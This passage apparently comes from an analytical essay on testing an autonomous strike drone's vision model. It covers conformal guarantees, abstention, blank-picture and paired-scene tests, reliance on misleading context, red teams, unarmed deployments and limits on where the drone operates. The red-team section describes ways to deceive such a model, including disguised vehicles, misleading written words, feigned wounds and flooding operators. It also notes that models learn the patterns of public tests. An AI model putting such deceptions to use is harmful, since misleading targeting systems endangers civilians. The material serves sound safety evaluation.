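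The guarantee can also hold on average while failing completely for one kind of scene. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, as long as they were right for more than 95% of the older ones. Similarly, if 2% of a drone's scenes show a kneeling man with his hands hidden, a 90% guarantee could hold even if the right answer were missing from the sets for all of those scenes, as long as it was in about 92% of the others. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple method above tends to fall short on hard groups and exceed its target on easy ones.

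Ideally the guarantee would hold for each individual scene, but earlier work reviewed by Barber and colleagues proved this impossible in any useful form without assumptions about the data. However many scenes developers collect, the next one may differ from even the most similar ones in a way that no example showed. When predicting a number, such as blood pressure, a method that met this guarantee would have to give ranges of infinite average width. For a drone, the equivalent would be a set containing every possible answer.

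Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker guarantee, which has to hold only for groups above a certain size. A method that is right for 99.5% of all patients is right for at least 95% of any group that makes up at least 10% of patients, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. The researchers proved that no method can do much better than this crude solution. A drone that must be right 99.9% of the time in every group that makes up at least 2% of scenes would need to be right 99.998% of the time overall. That would take at least 49,999 calibration scenes, and the drone would probably refer most of what it saw.

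A guarantee is easier to achieve if developers name the groups beforehand. They can calibrate separately for daylight, dusk and smoke, and the guarantee then holds within each group. Barber and colleagues also describe a method for groups of similar cases, such as patients close in age and symptoms to a given patient. How practical the method is depends on how complicated the permitted groups are. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes further work on relaxed guarantees. The basic limit remains, however, and developers may not think to name farmers with unfamiliar rods as a group.

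### Guarantees for a system that can abstain

Conformal abstention also lets a model give no answer. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses the calibration scores to set two thresholds. A new picture's score is 1 minus the probability of the model's top answer. If the thresholds were 0.2 and 0.6, the model would give a single answer when its top answer had a probability of 95%, a set of possible answers at 67%, and no answer at 35%. A second program learns where to set the thresholds by balancing accuracy against the size of the sets and the number of abstentions.

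The method was tested on multiple-choice questions using older open models, with a target success rate of 90%. The largest model in the main results, with 34 billion parameters, reached at least 91% on each of five sets of picture questions. With that model, the method's AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.74 for a standard conformal method.

The success rate gives credit for abstaining and for sets that contain the right answer, so it does not show how often a single answer was right. A drone that identified a tourniquet as a wire with 97% confidence would have a score of 0.03 and would give only that wrong answer. The system also chooses among the three outcomes partly at random, so a weapon built this way might refer a scene on one pass and strike on the next, even if nothing had changed.

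A weapon needs a guarantee about the share of wrong answers among those it acts on. One way to get it is to try several thresholds on calibration scenes and calculate an upper limit on the error rate for each. When there are no errors, the usual formula gives the same limit as the rule of three. But trying 20 thresholds gives 20 chances of a lucky result, so each limit has to be stricter, and the 3 in the rule becomes about 6.

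*Look Again Before You Abstain* tests this kind of guarantee on claims about whether objects are present in pictures. A conformal filter had to abstain on more than 80% of the claims to keep the error rate among the rest below 5%. The paper's remedy is to let the system zoom in, crop the picture or examine it in some other way before it abstains.

A drone could make a closer pass in the same way, but adding a second look without recalibrating invalidates the guarantee, because the calibration scores came from single looks. If a wrong reading has a 5% chance of passing the threshold on each look, the chance that it passes at least once in three independent looks is 14%. Recalibrating with the whole procedure, extra looks included, restores the guarantee. On picture descriptions in which 20.6% of claims were hallucinations, the recalibrated system could approve 34% of the claims with a guaranteed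 error rate below 10%, compared with 24% for a system that could only abstain.

These are useful engineering tools, and a developer who can film the right scenes should use them. But if a wrong strike were a thousand times as bad as a referral, the guaranteed error rates would be 50 to 100 times what is acceptable for a weapon. The guarantees also still depend on exchangeability.

### Blank pictures

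Asking a model the drone's usual questions with blank pictures takes little work and can rule the model out before anyone films 300,000 buses. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model gives each answer with and without the real picture. A model fails if the frequencies hardly differ.

The researchers also found that just naming a public test made models' answers more accurate, which suggests that the models had learned the test's patterns in training. They therefore call for private tests without clues in the wording. A military tester should keep the questions and footage secret for the same reason. The tester should also repeat the blank-picture test for each kind of question, since a model can use the picture for one subject and ignore it for another.

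A model that fails a test on blank frames has a serious fault, but passing proves little. Trumbull's drone could answer "no vehicle" to every blank frame and still mistake one bus in ten for an armored vehicle.

### Paired scenes

Testers can check whether a model uses the detail that matters by changing only that detail. They might film an actor kneeling by a road and winding a bandage around his leg, then film him in the same clothes, pose and light with a coil of wire. In a third version his hands are out of sight, and the model should refer the scene to a person. Giving credit only when a model gets all three versions right exposes one that relies on the setting. A model that labels every scene "planting a bomb" would be right in half of the scenes with visible hands but would get no credit.

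*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, October 2026) gives a strong reason to test this way. It compared 18 open models on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. Some questions asked about random objects, such as a fork in a living room. Others asked only about objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in the same room, and half of those objects were absent. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two kinds of question was −0.15, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. With only 18 models, that is hard to distinguish from zero.

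A buyer who chose a model by its score on random objects would learn almost nothing about how it handles misleading scenes. The model that did best on POPE, a widely used test of hallucinated objects, was on average 3 to 21 percentage points worse than the best available model when most questions were misleading. A drone would be likely to make this kind of error, because a freshly dug roadside suggests a bomb much as a living room suggests a remote control.

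To measure how easily a model is misled, Mohammad and Younis used software to erase an object from 100 pictures, leaving the things that usually accompany it. They asked whether the erased object was there, and in the same edited pictures they also asked about an unrelated absent object. Subtracting the second error rate from the first gives the model's reliance on the scene, $R$, and removes errors that come from the editing or from a habit of saying yes. They then predicted a model's error in a new setting as

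$$E=E_0+R\,d,$$

where $E_0$ is its error on ordinary questions and $d$ is the share of questions in the new setting that mislead.

Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 40 points, while model B has 10% and 10 points. A is wrong less often than B until about 17% of scenes are misleading, after which B is the better choice. If half of the scenes are misleading, A is wrong 25% of the time and B 15%. Choosing models by this formula lowered the error rate from 30.4% to 18.8% on new pictures from two collections. On a third collection it brought no clear gain, although the researchers had predicted one.

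Models that relied more on a word pasted digitally onto a picture were also misled more often by real handwritten stickers, with a correlation of 0.93 across nine models not used to design the method. But a model's reliance on written words was a poor predictor of its reliance on the surrounding scene, so testers have to measure each kind of misleading clue separately.

Confidence was a poor indicator of these mistakes. Models misled by pasted text saying that a visible object was absent had an average confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on pictures without added text. Choosing the most confident model for pictures with such text could give an error rate more than 40 percentage points above the best model's.

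The study tests models only on whether objects are present, which is simpler than judging what a man is doing. It also uses open models, which may be weaker than the best of late 2026. Its design would still work for testing a weapon. Paired scenes show whether a model uses the decisive detail and how much a misleading setting raises its error rate. They do not show how often misleading scenes will occur in a given war, and an enemy can deliberately make them more common.

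### Removing evidence in stages

Testers can also film one scene in progressively dimmer light or from greater distances and record errors, confidence and referrals at each step. A safe weapon should refer more scenes as the picture gets worse, and its error rate on the scenes it still decides should stay below the limit. Testers can then find the point at which the warnings stop working. In Ferdous's food photographs, that point lay somewhere between moderate and severe darkness, and smaller steps would have located it more exactly.

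Each level of darkness needs enough trials. If the drone refers 90% of scenes at dusk, testers have to film 30,000 dusk scenes to get the 3,000 accepted answers needed to test an error limit of 1 in 1,000. Ten levels of darkness at three distances make 30 combinations, so a developer would probably test most of them lightly and concentrate on those just before the failure point. The commander could then forbid use of the drone beyond that point.

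Testers can easily vary darkness and distance in steps, but they have no scale for how unfamiliar a scene of farm work is. They can at least alter a model's own description of a scene, as Yang and colleagues did, to see whether its confidence responds to what it has written.

### An opposing team

Scenes that testers film at random will rarely include the ones an enemy would choose, so an opposing team tries to find those. Its members might weld scrap metal to a bus, write misleading words on an armored vehicle, or pretend to be wounded. They should also try to flood the operators with doubtful scenes.

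The result of an adversarial test depends on what the attacking team knows. A fair test would give one team only what an enemy could observe from the ground and give another a copy of the software, as if that team had recovered a crashed drone. The Department of Defense directive requires tests against adaptive enemies but lets the testers decide how much the teams know.

One scene that reliably produces a confident error can be enough to reject a weapon, because an enemy can repeat it. A failed search is harder to interpret. If ten testers find no such scene in a month, a hostile army, which will have more people and more time, still might. The result also can't be converted into an error rate, because the testers did not choose their scenes at random. After developers fix a fault, the testers have to search again, since the fix may have created another.

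### Monitoring a limited deployment

Only a deployment supplies scenes from the actual war. The safest way to run one is to send the drones out unarmed and record what they would have attacked. Fifty drones that each encounter 20 scenes an hour would record 1,000 scenes an hour. If every scene contained a bus, they would record 300,000 bus sightings in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous flying. Many sightings would be of the same buses, so there would be fewer independent trials, but the test is at least conceivable for vehicles.

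Reviewers have to check scenes in which the drone was confident, because it makes no referral when it is confidently wrong. They also have to check scenes in which it decided to fly on. A closer photograph is enough to identify a bus, but to find out what a man at the roadside was doing, reviewers might have to send someone to look for a bomb. If they can't establish what a scene meant, they can't count it as a trial.

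Once the drones are armed, a strike can destroy the evidence that would show whether it was a mistake. The enemy also has more reason to deceive an armed drone than an unarmed one, so data from the months of unarmed flying may not be exchangeable with data from armed flights. Monitoring therefore has to continue, and someone needs the authority to ground the drones when errors rise.

Near misses, such as the drone identifying a bus as an armored vehicle with confidence just below the threshold, can reveal a problem earlier than wrong strikes do. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft law that would create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets. A Senate committee approved the draft in June 2026, but it was uncertain whether Congress would pass it.

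Testing of this kind takes staff and time. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, although the draft law would have that office check that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons could endanger American and allied troops if it shortened testing and validation.

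### Restricting where and when the weapon operates

Trumbull proposes to make his drone safe by changing how it is used, rather than by improving its recognition. He suggests flying it at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where buses usually park. A commander can also limit the area and length of the mission, and use a smaller warhead so that a strike on a real armored vehicle does less harm to people nearby.

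Keeping the drone away from buses makes validation much easier. The table uses the same drone and the same limit of one wrong attack in a thousand.

| Buses per armored vehicle | Attacks that hit buses, no self-check | Mistakes the self-check must catch | Bus sightings needed, with no bus attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 300,000 |
| 10 | 50% | 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 9% | 99% | 3,000 |

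A restriction that keeps the drone away from 99 of every 100 buses cuts the required test from 300,000 sightings to 3,000. If armored vehicles outnumbered buses by 100 to 1, only about one attack in a thousand would hit a bus even without a self-check. If the area is small, testers can also film its roads in the season when the drone will be used, which makes the calibration scenes more like the ones it will encounter.

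The restrictions need validation too. Flying at night makes a mistaken strike less deadly, but the drone may misidentify more buses in the dark than the 10% it misidentifies in daylight. The rule about schools depends on an up-to-date map and an accurate position, which is difficult to get when an enemy jams satellite navigation. Still, testers can check a map and a clock more easily than they can check whether a model recognizes its own mistakes.

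This approach works for buses because they run in known places at known hours, but nobody can map in advance where men will kneel to tie a tourniquet. A commander could exclude every area where civilians or wounded soldiers might be, which would leave places such as the open ocean, where even Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work. In a village, restricting time and place would reduce the number of scenes to test, but testers would still have to show that the drone signals for human help when it misreads the man at the roadside.
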